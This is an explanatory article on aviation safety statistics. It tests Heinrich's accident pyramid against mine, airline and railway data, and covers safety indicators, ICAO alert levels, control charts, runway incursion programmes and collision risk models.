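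Heinrich defined a "major injury" as any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and most were not even fractures. The pyramid with fatal crashes at the top is a later adaptation that his figures do not support.

### Three separate claims

People who cite the pyramid may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Result that would count against it |
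|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio: each major event comes with a constant number of minor ones | Counts by severity from different places, periods and types of event | Ratios that differ by more than chance |
| Common causes: minor and major events happen for the same reasons | Causes of events at each severity, classified in the same way | Causes that are much more common at one severity |
| Prevention: reducing minor events reduces major ones | Major events in organisations that cut minor events, compared with similar organisations that did not | Major events stay level while minor ones fall |

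Minor and major outcomes can have the same causes without occurring in a fixed ratio. Seat belts, for example, reduce deaths without changing why cars crash, so they change that ratio. Fire-resistant cabin materials do the same for aircraft.

The claim that reducing minor incidents prevents crashes matters most to an airline and is the hardest to test directly. Suppose half the world's airlines adopted a programme that cut minor incidents, and this reduced their fatal accidents by 30%. At IATA's average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, researchers would need about 1.7 billion flights to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 40 years of the world's airline traffic. Researchers therefore have to study industries with more deaths or rely on indirect evidence.

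### The ratio is not fixed

In aviation, the ratio of all accidents to fatal ones has risen. Boeing's figures imply about 385 accidents in 2006–2015, 65 of them fatal, and 306 in 2016–2025, 31 of them fatal. That is about six accidents for each fatal one in the earlier decade and ten in the later one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

The ratio of reported events to death risk has changed even more. According to Barnett and Wang's article in Flight Safety Digest, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at the major American airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the death risk per flight fell to a third of its earlier level. The ratio therefore rose sixfold, although changes in reporting may explain part of the increase.

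In Boeing's data, fatal accidents declined faster than other accidents, but outside aviation the ratio has also moved the other way. Manuele cites American workers' compensation claims for injuries at work. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of claims between $10,000 and $50,000 fell only about a third as much as the number under $2,000, and the number above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much.

The ratio also depends on what the law requires organisations to report. Between 2000 and 2012, the American mines that Yorio and Moore studied reported 99,643 injuries that cost working time, 47,643 less serious injuries and 22,140 events that injured nobody. The events without injuries, which would form the base of a pyramid, were the smallest of the three groups. Mines have to report an event without an injury only if it is of a listed type, such as a roof fall or a fire that burns for more than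 30 minutes.

Health care and road traffic provide further evidence against a fixed ratio. The proportions of severe, moderate and minor outcomes vary widely among medication errors and among visits to emergency departments. In British road accidents, the proportions have changed systematically, which random variation around a constant ratio would not produce.

### Whether the causes are the same

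Minor and major events could have the same list of causes but in different proportions. The difference depends on how dangerous each cause is:

*share of accidents with a cause = share of incidents with that cause × (chance that an incident with that cause becomes an accident ÷ average chance for all incidents)*

The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) breaks down one manufacturer's incidents into 1,618 events, or links in a chain. People accounted for 49% of the links, the aircraft for 34%, maintenance for 13%, the environment for 2% and air traffic management for 1.5%. If an incident involving air traffic management were ten times as likely as average to become an accident, air traffic management would account for about 15% of accidents. An airline that set its priorities by incident counts would then give air traffic management a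 tenth of the attention it deserved. The factor of ten is only an assumption, but the same calculation works with other numbers.

Runway incursions are an example of this problem. In fiscal 2024, pilots caused most incursions in the United States, while controller errors contributed to most of the serious ones.

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) is one of the more careful tests of the common-cause hypothesis. Wright argued that earlier researchers had confused how often events happen, how severe they are and what causes them. She studied 240 incidents at one British railway company, grouped by whether they led to death or injury, damage, or only a near miss. She sorted their 750 causes under 21 headings and compared the proportions at each level of severity. The proportions differed significantly for only three headings, which were training, procedures and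 knowledge-based errors (mistakes in situations that a person's knowledge does not cover). She concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the hypothesis.

The 18 matches out of 21 are weaker support than they appear, because a sample of 240 incidents can miss large differences. Suppose the three groups had 80 incidents each, and one cause was present in 20% of the injury cases but only 10% of the near misses. A test would find a significant difference only about two times in five. But if all the causes were equally common at each severity, 21 independent tests at the 5% level would still find three or more significant differences by chance about one time in 12. Some differences may also reflect how people described an event, because Wright's incidents came from both management reports and a confidential reporting system for staff.

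Other studies disagree with one another. Yorio and Moore cite one that found different causes for minor and fatal accidents, and another, which Wright co-wrote, that found consistent causes. According to Wright, the 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, published under his name and those of two later authors, rejected the common-cause claim on the grounds that it confused the causes of frequency with the causes of severity.

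Nazeri, Barbara and colleagues (2008) applied contrast-set mining to aviation in *Contrast-Set Mining of Aircraft Accidents and Incidents*. The technique searches for combinations of factors that are markedly more common in one group of events than in another. Two factors may each be equally common in accidents and incidents but occur together much more often in accidents. A comparison of one cause at a time, like Wright's, would miss this.

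### Evidence from mines

Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a death there the next. The study was large enough for this, with 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives the factor by which each additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year. For events this rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability.

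| Event in the previous year | Number reported | Factor, each type on its own | Factor after allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

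Considered separately, all four types of event predicted deaths. Much of this was an effect of size, because larger mines have more events of every type and more deaths. Doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. After adjustment for hours worked, only disabling injuries and events without injury still predicted deaths, and their effects were much smaller.

Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury. This is a mistake because the effects in their model multiply rather than add. The correct figure is about 25 with the unadjusted factors and about 16 with the adjusted ones. The difference between these figures supports their conclusion that there is no fixed ratio.

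They also grouped mines by the number of working days lost to injury. After allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. The odds for mines that lost 16 days or fewer were not significantly different. This pattern looks more like Heinrich's triangle, but Yorio and Moore chose the cut-off points after trying several on the same data, which tends to exaggerate such patterns.

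Events without injury, the bottom layer of the accident pyramid, predicted deaths surprisingly well. In the year before a death, mines had 1.21 of these events per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 otherwise, nearly seven times the rate. The rate of injuries with lost days was only about twice as high. One possible explanation is that about 75% of the events without injury were falls of a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone.

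Another possible explanation is that a high count of roof falls just identifies underground mines, which could be more dangerous for many other reasons. Nearly half the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations, which are surface pits with no roof to fall. The model controlled for hours worked but not for the type of mine.

Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. Their data show that minor events predict deaths, but not that preventing them would save lives. Bad management could cause both cuts and fatal roof falls in a mine, and better gloves would reduce the cuts without making the roof safer. Manuele supports his argument by quoting a bulletin from the risk-management company DNV, which reported that managing small incidents well lowers their rate while the major accident rate stays the same or even rises slightly. He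 cites no figures from the bulletin.

### Evidence from airlines

Barnett and Wang tested whether airlines with more minor events were more dangerous to fly. They correlated non-fatal events per 100,000 departures with the death risk per flight for major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
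| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, the opposite of what we would expect if minor events predicted deaths. Barnett (1997) remarked in *Up Where We Belong?* that removing the minor events from the count made it a worse measure of death risk.

These correlations are weak evidence in either direction. If there were about ten airlines, two unrelated measures would typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, by chance. The four categories also overlap, so their correlations are not four separate results.

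A more serious problem is that a single airline's observed death risk over six years depends mostly on luck. Suppose the airlines' true risks typically differed from the average by 30%, each airline expected about one fatal accident, and its incident rate tracked its true risk perfectly. The correlation between incidents and fatal accidents would average only about 0.29, and in a group of ten airlines it would often be negative. So Barnett and Wang's test was very unlikely to detect even a perfect indicator.

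They concluded that data on non-fatal events do not help to measure current safety performance. A more cautious conclusion is that nobody has shown that such data help, at least for comparing large American airlines. There is still no evidence that ranking airlines by their total number of incidents reflects the risk of dying.

Near misses can help prevent accidents only if airlines act on them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how American airlines learn from accidents and near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk.

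Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires and to ice on the wings, which had led to accidents before, but looked less closely at an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stopped. Madsen worried that seemingly harmless near misses "might be slipping through the cracks".

An airline's record tends to improve after an accident even if the airline learns nothing, because of regression to the mean. That does not explain improvement after another company's accident, which is therefore better evidence of learning. The finding also suggests why a fall in minor incidents may not reduce accidents. Airlines may work hardest on the hazards they already recognise, while unfamiliar ones remain.

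### When the mix of events changes

Even if each type of incident always had the same chance of leading to a crash, the total number of incidents could fall while the risk rose. The expected number of fatal accidents is the sum over all types of event:

*expected fatal accidents = (events of type 1 × chance that each becomes fatal) + (events of type 2 × chance that each becomes fatal) + …*

The following figures, invented for illustration, describe a country whose airlines make the same number of flights in both years.

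| Type of event | Chance that one event becomes a fatal accident | Events, year 1 | Events, year 5 | Expected fatal accidents, year 1 | Expected fatal accidents, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strike | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Loss of separation | 1 in 10,000 | 960 | 960 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Serious runway incursion | 1 in 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 7,020 | 0.505 | 0.702 |

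Incidents fell by 30%, but the expected number of fatal accidents rose by 39%. In year 1 there were about 19,800 incidents for each expected fatal accident, and by year 5 there were 10,000. A regulator who treated this ratio as fixed would have forecast 0.35 fatal accidents for year 5, half the correct figure.

The mistake would be hard to detect from accident records. With about one fatal accident every two years, it would take roughly 90 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 39% rise in the fatal accident rate, even if the old rate were known exactly.

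Weighting each event by its chance of becoming fatal solves the problem in principle, but these chances are hard to estimate, especially for events that have rarely or never led to a crash. In this example, if a serious incursion had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming fatal, the risk would rise by 12% instead of 39%. It would still rise at any chance above about 1 in 6,700. An analyst can often be confident about the direction of a change without knowing its size, and testing several weights shows whether the direction stays the same.

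Real totals can lead to the same error because common events make up most of them. For example, serious runway incursions in the United States could double while the total number of incursions barely changed.

### Counting one type of event

Counts are much more informative within a single type of event that has a known path to an accident. Suppose losses of separation fall from 400 to 300 a year while traffic stays the same. If the chance that each one becomes a collision has not changed, the risk of collision by that path has fallen by 25%, and the analyst does not need to know whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The 95% interval for the fall is 13% to 35%, far narrower than any estimate from the collisions themselves could be.

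This reasoning depends on several conditions:

1. The events are similar to one another and the definition stays the same.
2. Past accidents or engineering analysis show how such an event can lead to an accident.
3. The chance that one event becomes an accident stays about the same. If an airport installs a warning system that stops most incursions from ending in a collision, the risk falls although the count does not.
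4. People or equipment record the same share of the events throughout.
5. The count is large enough for the change to exceed chance.

Manuele rejects Heinrich's ratio but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when a source of high energy is present, such as heavy vehicles or electricity. An aircraft at take-off speed and a falling mine roof both meet that condition. Flight attendants' sprained ankles do not, and they should not be counted on the same scale, however many an airline has. Heinrich sensibly restricted his ratio to events "of the same kind". Each kind would need its own ratio, but many users of the pyramid dropped the restriction.

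Concorde's tyre bursts meet some of these conditions. They were one type of event, and after 1979 engineers knew how a burst could endanger the aircraft, so counting them could have shown whether the hazard was growing or shrinking. But the stronger wheels and tyres introduced after 1979 changed the chance that a burst would cause serious damage, so later bursts were not equivalent to earlier ones.

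A count of one type of event measures the risk from that type alone. Only one of Boeing's 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025 was a mid-air collision. Even if losses of separation and the risk of collision both fell by 25%, the expected number of fatal accidents would therefore fall by less than 1%. To track its overall risk, an airline needs separate counts of precursors to several types of accident, including runway excursions and loss of control.

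## Choosing operational indicators and setting alert levels

An airline that wants separate counts for several types of accident has to decide which events to count and how large a change should prompt action. Modern aircraft record enough data for hundreds of possible indicators, but most of them would be useless. A usable indicator counts an event that can lead to an accident in a known way, has a fixed definition and happens often enough for a change to show. It should also be hard to manipulate, and automatic recording helps because nobody has to choose to file a report.

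The number of events an airline needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. If the old rate is known and the airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs enough flights to expect about 8 events at the old rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 50% rise takes about 30 expected events, a 20% rise about 165, and a 10% rise about 640.

| Indicator | Accident it can lead to | Recorded by | Main weakness |
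|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach | Runway excursion | Flight recorder | The count depends on software limits |
| Touchdown far along the runway | Runway overrun | Flight recorder | Needs an accurate touchdown position |
| Resolution advisory | Mid-air collision | Collision avoidance system | Includes false alarms and misses conflicts near the ground |
| Loss of separation | Mid-air collision | Radar or a controller's report | Treats slight and serious losses alike |
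| Runway incursion | Collision on the runway | Mostly reports | Most are minor |
| Voluntary safety reports | No particular type | Staff | Rise with trust as well as with danger |

### What ICAO asks for

Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standard on safety management, requires airlines, airports and air traffic providers to check their performance against indicators and targets. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) advises them to choose indicators that help with decisions rather than ones that are merely easy to measure, and to drop any that always give the same value. In its example, an organisation wants to halve its rate of 100 runway excursions per million movements within four years, and must get below 78 in the first year.

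That target works only for a large organisation. With a million movements a year and no improvement, the chance of getting below 78 by luck is about 1%. With 100,000 movements, the organisation expects ten excursions and meets the target with seven or fewer, which would happen by luck in 22% of years.

An alert level, which ICAO also calls a trigger, is a value that prompts an investigation. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets three, at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous year's average. If monthly figures follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, each level produces a predictable share of false alarms. The share is higher when the airline estimates the levels from only 12 monthly figures, because so few figures give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

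| Alert line | False alarms, exact limits | False alarms, limits from 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average + 1 standard deviation | 16% of months | 19% of months |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.9% |

An airline with 20 indicators should therefore expect about one false alarm a month at the second line. The method also favours erratic organisations, because the lines are higher when past results are more volatile. ICAO acknowledges this and says that triggers suit technical systems such as engines better than systems that depend on people. Annex 19 does not require a trigger for every indicator.

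Until now, Annex 19 has required each state to set an "acceptable level of safety performance". According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), states found this difficult, and more basic requirements for managing safety performance will replace it from 26 November 2026.

### Unstable approaches

A stable approach is one in which the aircraft reaches a set height at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. Airlines commonly base their criteria on a list that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2000, and that Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint for reference. It sets the height at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. From there down, the main conditions are:

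- a speed between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it
- a descent rate of no more than 1,000 feet per minute
- a position close to the correct path, with only small corrections needed
- landing gear and flaps set for landing, and suitable engine power
- all briefings and checklists complete

A crew that does not meet the conditions should go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away.

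Flight data monitoring finds unstable approaches after the flight. The software identifies when the aircraft passed 1,000 feet, compares the recorded speed, descent rate, path and flap position with the airline's limits, and flags any excess. For example, an approach flown at 163 knots when the reference speed is 140 counts as unstable. An analyst then removes events caused by faulty sensors. The rate is the number of flagged approaches divided by the number with usable data, which may be fewer than the airline flew. Recorders cannot show whether the crew finished the briefing, so the software tests only part of the definition of a stable approach.

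About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). These figures are nearly ten years old. At these rates, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would have 20,000 unstable approaches and continue all but 600 of them to a landing. Unstable approaches are frequent enough that a 10% change would be detectable within a month, even at much smaller airlines.

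### How strongly they are linked to runway excursions

In the 16 years of landing excursions that Blajev and Curtis cite, just over half followed a stable approach, although the Flight Safety Foundation has called the unstable approach the greatest risk factor for excursions. The Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides on the same work, gives the figure as 52%.

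The two statements are compatible. If 4% of approaches produce 48% of excursions, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion:

*relative risk = (48% ÷ 4%) ÷ (52% ÷ 96%) = 22*

The ratio of 22 combines two sets of data, and the airlines that had excursions may have flown more unstable approaches than the airlines used for the 4% figure. If 10% of their approaches were unstable, the ratio would be about 8, and at 20% it would be less than 4. Bad weather can also cause both the unstable approach and the excursion. Even if 22 is correct and unstable approaches cause all of the extra risk, eliminating them would prevent only about 46% of landing excursions.

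The link between unstable approaches and runway excursions is stronger for overruns, where the aircraft runs off the end of the runway, than for veer-offs, where it leaves the side. Curtis, in *Go Around Decision Making*, divides 520 excursions into 277 veer-offs and 243 overruns. His slide gives 66% of the veer-offs as following stable approaches and 44% as following unstable ones, which adds up to 110%. The 44% should almost certainly be 34%, because the totals then match the 52% and 48% above. With that correction, unstable approaches came before 63% of overruns and 34% of veer-offs, and the relative risks are about 41 and 12. Curtis lists wind as a factor in 40% of the veer-offs. An airline worried about veer-offs needs a second indicator, such as distance from the centreline at touchdown.

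An individual unstable approach is still unlikely to end in an accident. At the 4% rate, the 38 million flights in ICAO's data for 2025 included about 1.5 million unstable approaches. If all seven runway excursion accidents that ICAO counted that year happened on landing, and 48% followed unstable approaches, about 1 in 450,000 unstable approaches ended in such an accident. A pilot can continue unstable approaches for a whole career without learning that they are dangerous, which may partly explain why the go-around rate is so low.

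Going around has risks too. Flight crews told Blajev and Curtis that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Crews would have made 33 times as many go-arounds from unstable approaches if they had gone around from all 1.5 million. Blajev and Curtis accept that a go-around makes sense only when continuing is riskier, and they found that pilots considered the existing criteria unrealistic. The indicator therefore counts both dangerous approaches and some that a sensible crew would continue.

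Blajev and Curtis also claim that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around would have avoided (83%). But approach and landing accidents also include tail strikes and landing gear failures, to which the 83% does not apply. The Foundation elsewhere puts excursions at a third of all accidents, which would make the preventable share about 28%. Even that is probably too high, because investigators judged with hindsight and some excursions happen on take-off.

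### Losses of separation and resolution advisories

Controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or a set distance apart horizontally, typically five nautical miles en route and three near an airport. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft have neither. En route, a pair passing 4.9 miles apart adds as much to the count as a pair passing half a mile apart. Grouping losses by the share of the minimum that remained, such as above 75%, 50–75% and below 50%, shows how many were serious. The choice of threshold matters as much here as it did at Washington, where it changed the monthly count from about two to 390.

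Dividing losses of separation by flights does not fully adjust for traffic, because each loss needs two aircraft. If traffic in the same airspace grows by 20%, the number of possible pairs grows by 44%. A sector with 100 losses in 100,000 flights would then have about 144 in 120,000, and the rate per flight would rise by 20% even though the controllers were working just as well. The higher rate is correct for passengers, since each flight meets more traffic. To judge the controllers, an analyst should divide by the number of pairs that would have come too close without their help, or use the square of the traffic to approximate that number.

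The collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory when it projects that another aircraft will come dangerously close within about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. The projection does not take into account the pilots' intentions, so an aircraft climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another may trigger an advisory even though its crew is about to level off as cleared.

A fall in such false alarms can be mistaken for a fall in real conflicts. Suppose an airline has 200 advisories a year, of which 160 come from fast climbs and 40 from real conflicts. It trains pilots to climb more slowly near their cleared level, and the advisories from fast climbs fall to 80. The total drops by 40%, but there are as many real conflicts as before. The training is worthwhile because false alarms can lead crews to make sudden manoeuvres, but the airline should report the two groups separately.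 It should also track how often crews followed the advisory, because that shows whether the last defence works.

### A control chart for one airline

A control chart shows each month's rate against limits based on past performance. The following figures are invented. An airline flew 40,000 approaches last year, of which 1,600 were unstable, so its average rate is 4.0%. With *n* approaches in a month, the limits are

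*limit = average ± k × √(average × (1 − average) ÷ n)*

where *k* is 2 for a warning and 3 for a signal. The square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. For 2,400 approaches it is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,400), or 0.40 percentage points.

| Month | Approaches | Unstable | Rate | 2 standard deviation limits | 3 standard deviation limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2,400 | 120 | 5.0% | 3.2–4.8% | 2.8–5.2% | Warning |
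| May | 3,600 | 158 | 4.4% | 3.3–4.7% | 3.0–5.0% | Ordinary |
| August | 4,400 | 220 | 5.0% | 3.4–4.6% | 3.1–4.9% | Signal |
| November | 2,700 | 70 | 2.6% | 3.2–4.8% | 2.9–5.1% | Signal |

February and August have the same rate, but only August is outside the wider limits, because it had more flights and the rate varies less by chance when there are more flights. A single limit based on the average month would be 5.02%, and neither month would exceed it. The airline had 44 more unstable approaches than expected in August, and its next step is to see whether the excess came from one airport, aircraft type or criterion. November's rate is suspiciously low, so the analyst should check for missing recordings and changed software before treating it as an improvement.

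The formula assumes that only chance changes the rate from month to month. Weather and runway closures change it too, so real data usually vary more. To correct for this, the analyst divides each past month's distance from the average by the standard deviation the formula gives for that month. If only chance were at work, the results would have a standard deviation of about 1. If their standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the limits should be 1.5 times as wide, and August becomes a warning rather than a signal. Very large airlines need this correction most, because limits based on chance alone are so narrow for them that almost every month would fall outside.

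Monthly limits often miss small, lasting changes. If the true rate rose from 4.0% to 4.4%, an average month would have about a 4% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the airline could wait two years for a signal. The yearly total would show the rise clearly, with about 1,760 unstable approaches against an expected 1,600. Two warnings in a row also deserve a response, because chance alone would produce them less often than a single signal.

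Resetting the limits every January, as ICAO's method does, can hide a slow deterioration. A rate that rises by 10% a year nearly doubles in seven years, yet in most months it stays within limits based on the previous year. The airline should keep a fixed baseline as well as the one it resets each year.

### Targets, thresholds and averages

ICAO warns that some indicators should have no target. Staff may stop reporting if managers set a maximum number of safety reports, or report trivia to reach a minimum. Bonuses tied to the number strengthen both effects. An airline can test for suppressed reporting by checking what share of the events detected by flight recorders crews also reported. If that share falls from 60% to 30% after the airline introduces a target, a drop in reports is not evidence of safer flying.

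Targets can distort automatic indicators too. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for how often crews go around from unstable approaches. The airline with 20,000 unstable approaches and 600 go-arounds has a rate of 3%. If it loosened its criteria so that only the 2,000 worst approaches counted as unstable, and these included all 600 go-arounds, its rate would rise to 30% with no additional go-arounds.

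Small changes to a software limit can have a large effect on the event rate because many flights that exceed the limit do so only slightly. Suppose that excess speed at 1,000 feet follows a bell curve with an average of 6 knots and a standard deviation of 8 knots. With a limit of 20 knots, 4.0% of approaches are too fast. At 22 knots the share is 2.3%, and at 25 knots it is 0.9%. When an airline changes a limit, it should reanalyse its old recordings with the new limit and correct the earlier rates. Otherwise, raising the limit will look like an improvement in flying.

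An average can hide a problem in one place. If the airline on the control chart flies 1,000 approaches a year to one difficult runway, and the rate of unstable approaches there rises from 4% to 12%, its overall rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.2%. World averages can hide regional changes in the same way. IATA's accident rate for all airlines fell in 2025, while the rate for North American airlines rose from 1.49 to 1.68 per million flights. The accident rate of African airlines fell by about a third, but their fatality risk rose from zero to 2.19 per million flights. These are small numbers, and chance may explain much of these changes.

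### The FAA's taxiway changes

The FAA reports that runway incursions at 98 airport locations fell by 77%, from an average of 0.83 to 0.19 per location per year, after changes such as rebuilt taxiways, new signs and better lighting. The FAA selects locations with at least three incursions in one calendar year, or an average of at least one a year over ten years. Because it selects them for their bad records, regression to the mean would produce some improvement even without these changes.

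At some of the locations, incursions had clearly fallen before the work. One location at Manchester, New Hampshire, had ten incursions in 2008 and none after 2011, but the airport did not finish its changes until 2022. One in Cleveland had five in 2008 and none in the 12 years before its rebuilt taxiway opened.

The FAA publishes yearly counts for each location, which allow a fairer test by separating the bad years that might have put a location on the list from the later years before the work. Of the 112 locations with completed changes, 57 had a bad record in 2008–2013 (three incursions in one year, or six in total) and at least one full calendar year of data after the work.

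| Period | Incursions per location per year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 1.2 |
| 2014 to the year before the work | 1.0 |
| Year after the work to 2024 | 0.3 |

Incursions fell by about 17% before anyone made changes, and 13 of the 57 locations had none in the middle period. The rate then fell by about 70% from the middle period to the last. Selection therefore explains only a small part of the improvement, and the changes probably reduced incursions substantially at these locations.

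The 70% may still be somewhat too high. The FAA may have listed some locations because of a bad year in the middle period, and light traffic during the pandemic reduced incursions in some of the later years. A location that meets the criteria again within three years of the work goes back on the active list and is dropped from the results, which therefore tend to leave out failures. The programme also has no comparison group of similar locations where airports did no work.

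AIN's *FAA Program Data Shows Runway Incursions Down 77% Where Geometry Was Fixed* also gives totals of 1,471 incursions before the work and 146 after. The 90% difference between these totals arises partly because most locations have many more years of data before the work than after it.

The 77% fall at the 98 locations amounts to about 63 fewer incursions a year, less than 4% of the roughly 1,700 nationwide. The figures do not include the severity of the incursions, so they cannot be used to measure how much the risk of a collision fell.

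The FAA's new main measure of success is a 45% reduction in its list of problem locations. The 45% appears to be the share of all 248 locations ever listed where airports have completed changes. The FAA keeps adding locations, and 136 were still active at the end of fiscal 2025, close to the 140 candidates the programme started with. The measure would improve with every completed project, whether or not incursions fell.

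### Interference with satellite navigation

An indicator can also reveal a hazard that has not yet caused a recorded accident. For example, jamming blocks the satellite signals that aircraft use to find their position, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the aircraft calculates the wrong position. This could lead a crew into closed airspace or cause false terrain warnings, and crews who get many false warnings may start to ignore real ones.

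Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming in IATA's incident database rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%. IATA's announcement does not give the number of reports or flights covered. More airlines may have joined the database, and crews who have heard about spoofing are more likely to recognise and report it. If the flights covered had grown by 30% and crews had become 50% more likely to report, reports would have risen by 95% even if interference itself had not increased. That would more than explain the rise in jamming reports, but not the rise in spoofing reports. Some of the spoofing increase is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

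Alert levels based on the previous year are of little use for a hazard that grows this fast, because they would be exceeded at once and then rise to match the higher rate. A better measure would use the estimates of position accuracy that aircraft broadcast. Analysts could divide the number of flights with a sudden loss of accuracy by the total number of flights through the same region. For jamming, this would largely remove the effect of reporting habits. Spoofing is harder to detect this way, since an aircraft that accepts a false signal may report its wrong position as accurate.

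## Modelling how precursors become accidents

An airline that knows how often a precursor happens still has to work out how likely it is to end in an accident. The basic method multiplies the frequency of the precursor by the chance that every remaining barrier fails:

*accident frequency = precursor frequency × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails, given that barrier 1 has failed) × …*

A barrier is anything that can stop the precursor from becoming an accident, such as a warning, a procedure or a pilot's action. Barriers often fail together for the same reason, so an analyst needs the probability that each one fails given that the precursor has occurred and the earlier barriers have failed. Multiplying the barriers' average failure rates instead will usually underestimate the probability of an accident.

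### An event tree for a runway incursion

An event tree starts with a precursor and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities of its branches. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a vehicle or aircraft enters a runway in front of a landing aircraft 40 times a year, and 5% of these conflicts happen in fog.

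| What goes wrong | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller does not resolve the conflict in time | 5% | 50% | 7.25% |
| The surface radar gives no useful alert | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The landing crew does not see the obstacle in time | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| The two would meet if nobody acted | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All four | 0.025% | 2% | 0.049% |

Multiplying the averages gives a collision probability of 0.049% per conflict, or one collision in about 51 years. Treating the two kinds of weather separately gives 95% × 0.025% + 5% × 2%, or 0.124%, which is one collision in about 20 years. Fog accounts for 5% of the conflicts but 81% of the expected collisions, because it obscures the view of the controller and the crew at the same time.

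If the share of conflicts in fog doubles to 10% while the total stays at 40, the expected time between collisions falls from 20 years to 11. The average failure rates rise only to 9.5% for controllers and 17% for crews, and an analyst who multiplied those averages would expect one collision in 31 years.

Barriers also failed together in the Washington collision. According to the NTSB, the airliner's collision avoidance system gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but the crew had learned not to manoeuvre on that alone and was busy landing. The crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, but the jet was too low for the system to issue one. Being close to the runway therefore disabled one barrier and weakened another. In the tower, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the workload contributed to inadequate traffic advisories and missing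 safety alerts.

### Collision risk between flight levels

When precursors are small errors that every aircraft makes, analysts can calculate collision risk from measurements of those errors. P. G. Reich, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, developed the standard model in the 1960s for traffic over the North Atlantic. It represents each aircraft as a box with the aircraft's length, wingspan and height, and estimates how often two boxes will overlap.

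For aircraft flying in opposite directions on the same route, one level apart, a simplified version is

*fatal accidents per flight hour = passings per flight hour × chance of lateral overlap × chance of vertical overlap*

The full model adds traffic in the same direction and small terms for sideways and vertical speed.

The best-known application of Reich's model is the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), which cut the vertical spacing between aircraft at roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The National Bureau of Standards (1976), an American government laboratory, had already described the model as one way to judge a smaller spacing. ICAO's design figures for the programme were 2.5 passings per flight hour, a 5.8% chance of lateral overlap and a 1.7 in 100 million chance of vertical overlap. Multiplied together, these give about 2.5 fatal accidents per billion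 flight hours.

One target level of safety, the highest acceptable risk, covers collisions caused by poor height-keeping. Another covers collisions from all causes, including mistakes by pilots and controllers, and is set at 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The FAA's *RVSM Safety and ASE* (2017) translates this second target into roughly one fatal accident every 20 years in the continental United States, which had about 9.8 million flight hours in 2015. The model counts a collision as two accidents, one for each aircraft, so this means about one collision every 40 years.

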